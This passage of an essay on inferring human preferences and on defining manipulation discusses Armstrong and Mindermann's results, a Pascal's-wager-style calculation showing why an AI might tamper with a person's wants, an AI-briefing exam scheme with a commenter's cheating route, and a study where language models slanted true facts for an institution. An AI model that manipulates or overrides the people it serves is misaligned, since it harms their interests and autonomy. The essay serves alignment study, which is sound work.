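Now suppose an AI has to act on Mara's behalf and knows her policy but not her wants. Its regret is how far the result falls short of the best it could have achieved, scored by her true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved for a similar problem. If σ is the AI's own policy, then whatever σ is,

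max over r of Reg(σ, r) ≥ ½ · max over σ′ and r of Reg(σ′, r)

Whatever policy the AI follows, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Since every reward function fits Mara's behaviour, the AI can't rule out that this one is hers.

For example, suppose the AI can either tear up the contract or let it stand, and outcomes score between -1 and 1. The most it can lose is 2 points, by picking an option worth -1 when the other was worth 1. An AI that always tears up the contract risks losing the full 2 points. An AI that tosses a coin averages 0 in that case, so its expected loss is 1 point. This is half the maximum, and no other strategy has a lower expected loss in the worst case.

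The general proof compares any reward function r with its reverse, -r. Whatever the AI gains under r it loses under -r, so its regrets under the two functions add up to the difference in reward between the best and worst policies. At least one of the regrets must therefore be half that difference or more.

This describes the worst case and doesn't predict that a real AI would do so badly. An AI with good reason to think Mara likes her bakery would do much better on average than one that tosses coins, but that reason has to come from something other than her policy.

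### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often face similar problems. Infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, and a scientist picks a simple one. This preference for simplicity, known as Occam's razor, usually lets scientists choose among explanations that all fit the data, so one might expect it to rule out strange accounts of Mara.

To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a full description of it. They then compare K for different decompositions.

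First, no decomposition into a planner and a reward function can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to a program that writes out the decomposition gives a program that writes out the policy.

Second, the degenerate decompositions are hardly longer than the policy. Given a program for Mara's policy, a programmer needs only a few more symbols to write "score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and take the highest score". The contrary planner needs a couple of minus signs on top of that. The habit account needs the policy and a zero. So for each degenerate pair and for every pair (p, r) that fits Mara's behaviour,

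K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, r) + c

where c is the small cost of the extra instructions.

Third, every decomposition is about as long as its reverse. A programmer can turn the ordinary account of Mara into the reversed one by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the lengths of the two accounts differ by at most c.

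Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is to claim that any reasonable decomposition, meaning one that matches human judgements about who is being rational, is much longer than the degenerate ones. Their main argument is that it has to specify how far Mara falls short of her own best interests in every situation. In the experiment where students bid for goods after writing down digits of their social security numbers, a reasonable decomposition would have to specify how much of each bid came from the digits, why the digits seemed to affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine, and which students were most susceptible. The degenerate decompositions contain none of this detail, because in each of them the person's shortfall is the same in every situation.

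They add that people's judgements of rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular "reasonable" account of Mara would therefore contain information about the culture and history of the person who wrote it, and that information isn't in Mara's policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour, and haven't found one.

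### What is proved

The first theorem and the regret bound need no assumption about simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that, for a sensible programming language, the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible and a pair and its reverse have nearly equal length. They conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer, but describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative.

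The conjecture could well be false. The arguments for it show that a reasonable account of Mara is complicated, but they would also need to show that it is more complicated than her behaviour, which is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces everything Mara does may work by representing her wants and her ways of reasoning, since something like that goes on in her head. The degenerate pairs would then contain this same program plus a few extra symbols, so they would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair.

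Even a slight difference in length can matter a lot, because the usual way to turn lengths into probabilities halves the probability for each extra binary digit. An account that is 20 digits longer starts out about a million times less likely. If the reversed account of Mara is even a few digits longer than the ordinary one, an observer who trusts this method should already favour the ordinary one. But this confidence would come from how many digits a programming language uses for a minus sign, which has nothing to do with Mara, and no later observation of her could correct it.

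The same trick works on physics, but it does no harm there. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the paper's result, discusses a rival to general relativity that makes exactly the same predictions. No experiment could tell the two apart, but a physicist can use either and get the same answers. The choice between two accounts of Mara that make the same predictions does matter, because someone who acts on the ordinary account tears up the contract, while someone who acts on the reversed account defends it.

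Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. We could count a program's running time as well as its length, but the habit account takes no longer to run than the policy itself, and the other two degenerate accounts can be nearly as fast if the planner can read the reward function's code. If we choose the simplest reward function, we get the habit account, which gives every outcome a score of zero. If we choose the simplest planner, we get the perfect and contrary planners. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three accounts, but an observer could then treat Mara as a creature of habit in half of her situations and a perfect planner in the other half, which is no more sensible.

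### Languages, evidence and brains

The most technical objection to the simplicity results is that they depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-symbol command for Mara's real wants and way of reasoning, the true decomposition would be the shortest by far. Switching languages provably changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as you like. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as picking the highest score or changing a sign take only a short program. Ordinary programming languages qualify, although there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The objection makes the results conditional, but it doesn't help the observer much, because designing a language that gives the right answer would require already knowing what Mara wants.

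Another objection is that we should watch Mara in more surroundings. This works for some kinds of ambiguity. If a rational driver takes the coast road every day, we can't tell whether she likes the view or the speed, but we can find out by watching what she does when roadworks make it slow. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a method that learns from a person across several environments, and shows that it can work despite some human error. If the person behaves as though following a reward function close to her true one, the learned reward function carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about her goal, or whose choices are somewhat more random than the method assumes.

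It doesn't cover someone whose reasoning fails in unknown ways. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Mara would do in every situation, and the ordinary account and its reverse predict the same behaviour in all of them, so there is no further situation that could tell the two apart.

We could also examine how Mara reaches her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which this might work. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his behaviour that he will probably win. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. If we could read her reasoning as a computer program, with one variable labelled "cards" and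 another labelled "Bob's behaviour", we could tell which motive she had.

This is an advance on behaviour alone, and it shows that the theorem about policies doesn't automatically extend to everything we might learn about a person. But somebody still has to decide which pattern of brain activity counts as an estimate of winning and which counts as a wish, and Steiner's argument about the thermostat suggests that the brain itself doesn't determine which is which.

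### How people manage it

The most natural objection is that people every day work out what others want from how they behave. Mara's sister can easily tell that Mara loves the bakery and that a sleepless night clouds her judgement, and most of their friends would agree. If the theorem applied to people as well as machines, it seems this should be impossible.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the argument does apply to people. People still reach similar conclusions about one another, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which aims a person is likely to have and what counts as reasoning well. Mara's sister, for example, assumes that people think worse when they are exhausted, that they usually don't want the opposite of what they pursue, and that someone who has run a bakery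 for years probably cares about it.

This view seems correct as far as it goes. Even the experiments showing that exhaustion harms reasoning rely on a normative assumption as well as observation. They score people on tasks where everyone already agrees on the right answer, such as adding up numbers, and assume that the volunteers are trying to get it. *Supervised Reward Inference* deliberately makes the same kind of assumption.

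The method in *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) learns how people behave on tasks where the researchers already know the goal, then uses this to infer unknown goals. That works if people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings, which is another assumption.

The reply also leaves open whether the shared assumptions are true. Mara's friends might agree with each other because they are right about her, or because they grew up with the same ideas about tired people and family businesses. Their success at predicting her doesn't show that they are right, because the reversed account predicts her equally well.

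### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

If an observer has to assume something about how Mara reasons, it matters how accurate that assumption must be. A roughly correct model of human error might give a roughly correct picture of her wants or a completely wrong one. Most of the theoretical work since 2018 concerns this question.

Even a correct model leaves some ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour fixes the reward function only up to a "potential", a number attached to each situation. Suppose Mara values next year's points at 95 per cent of this year's. Give her 95 points when she arrives in some situation and take away 100 when she leaves it a year later. Losing 100 points next year is equivalent to losing 95 today, so the two changes cancel and she behaves as before. We could add matching bonuses and deductions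 of any size, and her behaviour would never reveal them. They are harmless as long as her circumstances stay the same.

Bonuses and charges that seem to cancel stop being harmless when the observer gets a detail wrong. Suppose the observer thinks that Mara values next year's points at 94 per cent of this year's. A bonus of 94 points this year and a charge of 100 next year then seem to cancel, so the observer can't exclude a reward function that contains them. But Mara really values next year's points at 95 per cent, so she loses 1 point. If the bonus and charge were a hundred times larger, she would lose 100 points, which outweighs the 10 that she cares about in the contract.

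In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that this problem affects all three standard models of human choice. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about what the person's actions lead to, the inferred reward function can be almost unrelated to the true one. They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with wants is safe against arbitrary small errors in the observed behaviour.

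These are also worst cases. Skalse and Abate point out that their proof about small errors in behaviour relies on people who hardly care about anything, for whom a tiny change in behaviour could reflect the opposite wants. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which a wrong model of human irrationality led to large mistakes about wants and a less wrong model led to smaller ones. Some errors are also tolerable. One standard model, which assumes that people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones at random, still gives nearly the right answer when a person acts as if she had slightly different wants. The work on several environments requires much the same condition. Mara's sleepless night doesn't meet it if the ordinary account is right, because she acts as if she wanted the opposite of what she wants.

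An observer with the wrong model may get no warning that it is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the calculation still produces a definite reward function, which need not be the person's own. The person's beliefs are also unknown. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's picture of the world. In the version of Mara's story where the buyer lies to her, the observer has to infer both what she wanted and what she believed about the cancellation clause.

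The less we assume about how a person chooses, the less we can learn about what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person who is still finding out what she likes. If we assume only that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero over time, we can eventually learn which action is best for her in each situation, but no method can reliably recover how much better it is than the others. To recover the actions' scores, the paper has to assume a specific formula for how her choices depend on them. An observer who made only the weaker assumption about Mara might learn that refusing was best for her, but not whether signing lowered her score by 1 point or 10.

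The problem also arises when people compare two options, which is how many AI developers collect preferences. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models such a choice with three quantities: how much better one option is, how much attention the person pays to the difference, and any habitual leaning towards one side. If people split evenly between two contracts, the contracts may be equally good, or one may have a terrible clause on page thirty that hardly anyone notices. Xing proves that we can't separate the three quantities from choices alone, however many we collect.

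Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, and most people choose the better option in every pair. But they notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other two. As a result, the standard method, which gives each option a single score, ranks B above A.

Xing proposes recording more than the choice. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer gave almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but the time taken gave some. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The experimenters had set the angles, so they could check what a slow answer meant. Nobody can check this for Mara, who might take a long time over a contract because she is torn,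 careful or tired.

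## The view that manipulation cannot be identified without a model of the person

Mara's behaviour doesn't show whether exhaustion made her act against her wishes or freed her to follow them. So even a friend who saw everything would have to assume something about what she wants and how she reasons before calling the buyer's actions manipulation or help. Philosophers more often judge such cases by the methods used, but Armstrong has argued in several essays that an honest adviser and a manipulator can use the same ones.

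### A switch for tampering

A person's policy also covers situations in which they have been drugged, so it already contains the effects of manipulation. In an appendix to their paper on Occam's razor, Armstrong and Mindermann make this explicit by adding a switch to every situation. The switch is at 0 if nobody has tampered with the person and at 1 if somebody has. An AI sets it at the start, after which it never changes, and it affects only how the person behaves. If the AI chooses 1, it also picks a new reward function, and from then on the person does whatever would best satisfy that function. Armstrong and Mindermann assume for simplicity that the person reasons perfectly when the switch is at 0.

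This applies to the version of Mara's story with the drug, where she refuses the contract at 0 and signs it at 1. The drug may have changed her planner, her wants, both or neither, so there are four possible accounts.

| Account | Her planner after the drug | Her wants after the drug | What the drug did |
|---|---|---|---|
| New want | Still chooses perfectly | She wants to sell | Gave her a new want, which she then satisfied |
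| Lucky replacement | Signs whatever she wants | She wants to sell | Took over her reasoning, but happened to make her do what she now wants |
| Override | Signs whatever she wants | She wants to keep the bakery | Made her act against what she wants |
| No effect | Still chooses perfectly | She wants to keep the bakery | Nothing, so she would still refuse |

Her signature rules out only "no effect". Of the other three accounts, only the override account gives her grounds for complaint against the buyer. Armstrong and Mindermann think that anyone with ordinary intuitions would consider that account by far the most likely, but those intuitions are normative assumptions that we can't infer from her behaviour.

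The choice of account matters because it can reverse what the AI should do. In an earlier version of the model, from *Rationality and overriding human preferences*, an AI can secretly inject a man with heroin. If it does, he will seek more heroin, and if it doesn't, he will enjoy a feast. On one account, he wants enjoyment that people would generally accept as genuine, whether or not he is injected. The feast then scores 1/2 and the heroin 0, so the AI should leave him alone. On another account, the injection makes him want pleasure of any kind, and heroin scores 1 by that standard, so the AI should inject him. The post adds that one could also describe people as wanting opioids, with reasoning that fails whenever nobody injects them.

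### Override as regret

Armstrong and Mindermann define override in terms of regret, which is calculated with the reward function from whichever account we have chosen. An AI overrides a person when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. On the override account of Mara's case, refusing scores 0 and signing scores -10, so drugging her has a regret of 10 and leaving her alone has none. On the new-want account, selling might score 5 once she has taken the drug, so leaving her alone has regret instead.

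One advantage of this definition is that it allows for degrees of manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann want it to cover everything from manipulative advertisements to coercive brain surgery, and an advertisement that gets someone to buy a slightly worse soap causes only a little regret. The definition also distinguishes informative from manipulative advertising by what the customer does afterwards, provided we already know what the customer wanted.

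The definition has trouble with threats, however. Suppose that refusing would now get Mara's brother hurt, which scores -100. Signing, which scores -10, is then her best option. The earlier post compares what she does with the ideal response to the same situation, and by that measure the threat has no regret. The formula in the appendix compares the AI's actions with one another, so the threat has a regret of 10, because the AI could have chosen not to make it. But if we apply that formula outside the simple set-up with the switch, it also gives a high regret to burning down the bakery, which harms Mara badly but isn't manipulation.

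### No neutral zero

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out a more serious problem, which is that regret has no natural zero. The definition compares what the AI did with the best it could have done, so if the AI could have made Mara perfectly rational and didn't, that also counts as an override.

Suppose Mara undercharges for wedding cakes and loses 10 points over the years as a result. An AI that could have cured her of the habit but did nothing has a regret of 10, and so does an AI that drugged her into signing away the bakery. The formula doesn't distinguish between them, although most people would say that the first AI was unhelpful and the second manipulated her.

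The earlier post defends this result by arguing that an AI that worked out what we wanted and then watched us struggle would have failed at its job. That is a fair standard for an assistant but a strange one for manipulation, because it implies that any stranger who declines to give Mara business advice has overridden her.

We could instead measure from what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. The idle AI then correctly scores zero. But an AI that operated on Mara's brain while she slept, so that she always charged the right price, would count as having helped her by 10 points. Armstrong and Mindermann say in a footnote that the main thing missing from their formalism is any notion of "mental integrity" or "self-determination". Moving the zero point wouldn't add one, because the objection to the operation doesn't depend on how many points Mara ends up with.

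The earlier post also suggests testing whether the person's behaviour still depends on what they want. Someone who is merely clumsy would act differently if they wanted different things, though never very well, while someone whose reward an AI had overridden would act the same way regardless. This separates Mara's pricing from the drug without needing a zero. But it misses the threat and the lie, because Mara's wants still guide what she does in both cases. She would ignore the threat if she didn't care about her brother, and she wouldn't need the false promise that she could cancel if she were happy to sell for good. The test also depends on how she would behave if she had different wants, which nobody can observe.

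### Why an AI might choose to override

Suppose that an AI works for Mara, tries to maximise her expected score, and is 99 per cent sure that tampering with her would leave her real wants unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann show why it might still tamper with her.

Take some invented numbers. Leaving Mara alone is worth 10 points whichever account is right, because the accounts only disagree about what she wants after tampering. The AI can also choose which new want to aim for, so it looks for one that is very easy to satisfy and does little damage to the old one. It might consider turning Mara into someone who stacks trays at the bakery all day. If stacking trays were then what she really wanted, this would be worth 500 points. If she still wanted what she wants now, it would be worth 6, since she would at least still have the bakery. The expected value of the override is

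0.01 × 500 + 0.99 × 6 = 10.94

This is more than 10, so the AI tampers with her, even though it thinks this will almost certainly leave her worse off. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a very large reward makes up for a very small probability. With these numbers, the AI prefers the override whenever it thinks the new want has more than about a 0.8 per cent chance of being genuine.

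The 500 depends on the scale used for Mara's scores. Her behaviour doesn't tell us which scale to use, because she would make exactly the same choices if we multiplied all her scores by 50. The scale doesn't matter when there is only one candidate for her reward function, but it can decide the outcome when an AI averages over several. Armstrong and Mindermann limit the score at each step to between -1 and 1, which rules out wants of unlimited value. But a want that Mara fully satisfied at each of 500 steps would still score 500, while her real wants, which are harder to satisfy, might score 10 over the same time. Limiting the total to 100 would reduce the override's value to 6.94, and the AI would leave her alone. If the AI's doubt rose from 1 per cent to 5 per cent under the same limit, the value would be 10.7 and it would tamper with her again.

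The incentive is stronger if Mara doesn't reason perfectly. Suppose perfect planning would raise her score from 10 to 12. The AI can then take over her behaviour and make her pursue what she already wants, which scores 12 without the risk of giving her a new want. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot that served people as well as possible wouldn't always obey them, because people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, since the same robot would take control away from anyone who wasn't fully rational.

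So an AI can have a nearly correct model of Mara and still manipulate her. A better model might even make things worse. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI which learns what people value inevitably also learns where their reasoning fails, and can exploit this. To recognise that the sleepless night harmed Mara, an AI has to know that she signs things when she is exhausted, which the buyer also needed to know.

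### The same methods explain and mislead

Most AI systems that people use can't drug anyone, but they could manipulate people through conversation. Armstrong argues that requiring them to tell the truth isn't enough to prevent this, because explanation and manipulation use the same methods. An adviser who knows far more than Mara about selling businesses, and sincerely wants her to understand the offer, still has to simplify it. The adviser has to leave out details, including some that arguably matter, emphasise whatever makes the offer clearer and pass quickly over whatever would confuse her. A skilful manipulator does all of this too. Even an adviser who told Mara every relevant fact would have to choose which to tell her first.

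Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* gives the example of an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He asks his valet for the family photograph albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can change the will by putting a few good or bad pictures of one grandnephew on top. It would be better for the valet to bring a representative selection, or to ask what the billionaire wants to base the decision on and select for that. But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also likes flattery and would admit it with a little coaxing. It isn't clear whether an honest valet should coax him, or which photographs to bring if he never admits it. If the billionaire wants to give the money to charity instead, but has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, what the valet teaches him will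 partly decide what he values.

Designers could forbid an AI to use known methods of manipulation, such as threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. Armstrong thinks an AI could learn to avoid these, but this would be pointless if it could still talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. The alternative is to judge the AI by comparing where the person ends up with where they should have ended up, which requires knowing what the person wants. Armstrong adds that an AI that knew this could simply pursue it, and would have little need for a separate rule against manipulation.

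This goes a little too far, because anyone who knows roughly how Mara feels about her bakery can object to the drug without knowing what else she wants. Armstrong also accepts that an AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes. But the less extreme the method, the more the observer has to know about her.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to the essay that we could ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says that it is trying to get us to believe something, we can tell it to stop. If it hides this, it needs an elaborate set of lies to stay consistent under further questions, and we would have some chance of noticing them. Armstrong answered that a manipulative valet could say "I am helping you to write your will as well as you can", and that this might not even be a lie.

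### Slanted truths

Language models already slant true facts in much the way the valet could. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 versions of language models on 160 invented decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product. For each decision, a model received three facts in favour and three against. It wrote one neutral summary and, without being told to deceive, another on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to sign up.

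The models changed the order and wording of facts to suit the institution, but hardly ever dropped an unfavourable one. Favourable facts came before unfavourable ones 4 to 17 percentage points more often, depending on the model. Another language model scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the institution's goal, -1 if it worked against it and 0 if it was neutral. The average score rose by 0.15 to 0.30. A typical change would be to describe a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". The experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether these summaries would change anyone's decision.

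The researchers could measure the slant because they had each model's own neutral summary as a baseline and had decided in advance which facts counted in favour. They based that decision on a description of the reader's needs and circumstances, since the same feature can be an advantage to one person and a drawback to another. So this measurement also relied on a simple model of the person.

A statement can also be false without deceiving anybody. If everyone who sells a bakery overstates its profits by a fifth, and every buyer knows this, the exaggeration fools nobody. A seller who gave the true figure would mislead buyers into thinking the business was doing worse than it was. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) build an economic model of such cases in *Truth and Deception*. The sender of a report wants the listener to think highly of something, but faces two penalties. The penalty for lying grows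 with the gap between the report and the literal truth. The penalty for deception grows with the gap between what the listener ends up believing and what the sender believes.

In this model, the literal truth is a noisy guide to the facts, as exam grades are to ability. A heavier penalty for lying therefore makes reports less exaggerated but also less informative, because the sender passes on more of the noise. A heavier penalty for deception makes reports more informative but more exaggerated. In one example, the sender knows the facts exactly, the noise in the language varies as much as the facts do, and a listener who hears nothing has an error of 1. With a lying penalty of 1 and no deception penalty, a listener who hears the report has an error of 0.5. Adding a deception penalty of 1 cuts that error to 0.28, while the average exaggeration grows from 0.5 to 0.62.

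These results assume a listener who knows the sender's motives and corrects for them perfectly, which Mara may not do. But even for a perfect listener, whether a report deceives depends on what the listener expected, which nobody can learn by checking the report against the facts.

### Better informed and worse off

Suppose Mara expects her share of the bakery to bring her $2,000 a month, and thinks she would get $1,000 a month if she sold it and invested the money. Both guesses are too high, since the share brings in $667 a month on average and the investment would bring in $500. But she ranks the two options correctly, so she keeps her share, which is the better choice. Computer scientists call this kind of problem a two-armed bandit, after a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different unknown rates.

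The buyer now shows her the bakery's genuine monthly accounts and says nothing about investments. If each month's figure counts as much with Mara as her original guess did, then after n typical months she expects the share to bring in

(2,000 + 667n) / (n + 1)

dollars a month. Three months of accounts bring this down to about $1,000. The fourth brings it down to about $930, so she sells, and is $167 a month worse off from then on.

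Everything the buyer showed her was true. Her picture of the bakery became more accurate, and she drew the right conclusion from what she knew. If asked beforehand, she would have agreed to look at the accounts, because someone who reasons this way never expects to lose by looking at free information. She lost because the buyer corrected only one of her two mistakes.

If the buyer did this on purpose, it seems right to call it manipulation. But an accountant who had only the bakery's books might do the same thing innocently. To notice anything wrong, an observer would need to know that Mara was choosing by income and that she was too hopeful about investments, a subject that never came up. If she had expected only $400 a month from investing, the same accounts would have done no harm, because no number of typical months would have lowered her estimate for the bakery that far.

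### Whether understanding can be tested

Explanation may differ from manipulation in that it leaves the person with a better understanding of their situation. Armstrong doubts that this distinction helps, because understanding is hard to measure and because an AI rewarded for producing it is still aiming at a particular state of someone's mind. Byrnes makes the related point in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that an AI can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands it.

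One reply is that teachers also aim at a state of mind, and they seem to measure understanding well enough. Nobody thinks a teacher manipulates a class by wanting it to understand fractions. Armstrong answered that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so we use some of our own values when we decide that it isn't. That answer is true of the curriculum as a whole but much less convincing for fractions.

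In *True understanding comes from passing exams*, Armstrong also proposes a way for an AI to do what teachers do. A true answer can be useless or worse. An AI might correctly say that a plan will reduce cancer, without mentioning that this is because everyone will be dead. Under the proposal, the AI briefs a person, who must answer a yes-or-no question that a computer picks at random from an enormous set. The AI is rewarded only if the person answers correctly. The AI can't predict the question, and the set is too large for anyone to memorise, so its best strategy should be to make the person understand. A second AI puts the question into plain language. It hasn't seen the evidence that settles the answer, so it can't give the answer away. The exams would be occasional and unannounced, so most conversations could go ahead without one.

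One commenter found a possible way to cheat. The first AI could get the person to memorise a compressed code as a row of imaginary objects, and the second could turn a technical question into "Is the third object a warm colour?" The person would answer correctly without understanding anything. Armstrong conceded that this might work but thought it fragile, because both AIs would have to know the code exactly.

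An exam would expose Mara's buyer only if it included the right question. Mara would answer questions about the bakery's income better after seeing the accounts than before, but she would fail a question about whether the bakery or the investment pays more. A large set of questions would probably include that one, but a random draw would rarely pick it, and the examiner would have to know what Mara was trying to decide to give it extra weight.

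Another reply is that we don't need to define manipulation if we can define good explanation. In computer security, a system that blocks known threats still lets in any that nobody has thought of, while one that runs only approved programs keeps new threats out by default. Similarly, an AI that could speak only in ways that met a definition of good explanation would stay silent in doubtful cases. This would prevent some useful conversations, but a definition that was too narrow would do less harm than an incomplete list of forbidden tricks.

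Armstrong agreed that explanation can probably be defined, but was not confident that anyone could define it in a way that excludes manipulation. Explanation and manipulation can occur in the same conversation. If Mara's sister goes through the bakery's accounts with her until two in the morning, Mara may end up able to answer any question about them but caring less about the bakery than she did before.

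## The view that manipulation is defined by the means it uses

We can object to the buyer's drug without knowing whether Mara secretly wanted to sell. Most philosophers who define manipulation build on such judgements and look at how the influencer got the result. If they succeed, a stranger who knows nothing about what Mara wants could recognise manipulation, and engineers could forbid an AI to use certain means without first inferring her values. The description of those means has to cover what the buyer does but not what the neighbour, notary, sister and doctor do.

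Philosophers usually start by comparing manipulation with coercion and deception. Coercion works by force or threats, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts an employer's threat to fire someone for not working on Saturdays as coercion. Deception means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, which a true statement can do. For example, a seller can deceive people by truthfully mentioning "dozens of satisfied customers" of a pain remedy when there is no evidence that it works. By these definitions, the buyer coerces Mara with the threat and deceives her with the promise that she can cancel. Many philosophers count deception, but not coercion, as a form of manipulation.

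Defining manipulation as everything between coercion and rational persuasion would include dressing smartly for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. Most philosophers avoid defining it as wrongful influence, because they want the definition to help explain why manipulation is wrong, and because it sometimes seems justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation isn't wrong even by default, since no feature that makes an action wrong, such as deception or exploitation, occurs in every case. So if we call manipulation illegitimate, we should mean that it needs a justification, which it may sometimes have.

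### Getting past a person's reasoning

Many people first think of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The standard example is an advertisement that flashes "Drink Coke" too briefly for anyone to notice. Such advertisements probably don't work, but if they did, they would clearly be manipulation. Read strictly, though, this definition excludes almost everything else. Someone who is being guilt-tripped still thinks about what to do, and so does Mara when she weighs the threat or relies on the promise. The definition also fails to distinguish the buyer's drug from the doctor's prescription, since both bypass her reasoning.

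A looser reading counts any influence that doesn't work through reasons as manipulation, which covers far too much. A smoker who has known the statistics for years may take them seriously only after seeing a photograph of a diseased lung. The photograph adds no information and works through fear, but it probably improves the smoker's judgement. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) adds that we accept most of what trustworthy people tell us without thinking it through, yet they aren't manipulating us.

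Fear seems to be part of good reasoning when there is something to be afraid of, but how much fear is appropriate depends on the person. A smoker who wants to live to ninety should presumably be more frightened than one who has weighed the risk and prefers to keep smoking. Some philosophers say instead that a manipulator interferes with people's ability to respond to the reasons they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that there are many kinds of reasons, including moral ones, self-interested ones and those that merely seem good to the person, and that this definition doesn't specify which kind matters.

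*Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate before choosing, though Sunstein doesn't think any single definition covers every case. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) had earlier defined it as influence that doesn't "sufficiently" engage or appeal to that capacity. The word "sufficiently" is intentionally open because some decisions, such as whether Mara should sell a third of her bakery, call for more deliberation than others, such as choosing a sandwich.

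Sunstein also gives a counterexample to this earlier definition. A friend who uses disgusting pictures to put someone off a favourite food might be manipulating them, even though there is nothing wrong with liking a food without deliberating about it.

### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition explains why manipulation seems to threaten people's autonomy, since they can't resist or consent to an influence they don't know about. It also separates the drug in Mara's drink from the tablets her doctor prescribed. And we can apply it while knowing relatively little about her. We need to know what she noticed and what she could easily have found out, but not whether she wanted to sell.

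However, a lot of manipulation is open. Children who nag and friends who guilt-trip rarely hide what they are doing. Klenk mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can work even on buyers who know why the house smells that way. Another example is a subscription that takes one click to start but an exhausting series of steps to cancel, all of which the customer notices. Mara also knows that the buyer is keeping her awake.

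Perhaps manipulation requires hiding the intention, not the influence itself. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) separates these two kinds of secrecy. People may know that a video site is designed to keep them watching without knowing how it does this. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the purpose nor the method.

The definition also covers some influence that seems harmless. When the notary summarises the contract, Mara doesn't see how the choice and order of the three sentences affect her. She could find out by reading all forty pages, so whether the notary manipulates her by this definition depends on whether reading them counts as easy. Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, it ends as soon as the victim spots it. This would encourage regulators to train the public to spot tricks when they should be stopping the people who use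 them.

### Faulty beliefs, feelings and choices

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle instead defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. By these ideals, a belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the decision. Shakespeare's Iago gives Othello false beliefs, unfounded suspicions and unjustified jealousy, and Noggle's definition explains why causing each of these counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls views of this kind trickery accounts.

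Trickery accounts do well on several of the pairs. The neighbour's warning gives Mara a fear that fits the facts. The notary leaves her with a few false beliefs, but fewer than if she had signed without reading anything. The buyer's drug makes her more trusting than she should be, while the doctor's tablets reduce excessive anxiety. This last comparison assumes we know how anxious Mara ought to be about selling. If her anxiety was a reasonable response to a bad offer, the tablets made her emotions fit the situation less well.

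Noggle's answer is to use the influencer's own ideals. The doctor isn't manipulating Mara if the doctor sincerely believes that she is too anxious. An observer then has to know what the doctor thinks, but not how anxious Mara should be. On this view, however, sincere people can't manipulate anyone. A man who sells bomb shelters, lives in terror of war and works hard to terrify his customers would not be manipulating them. Other philosophers prefer an objective standard, which counts him as a manipulator but again requires the observer to know how afraid people should be.

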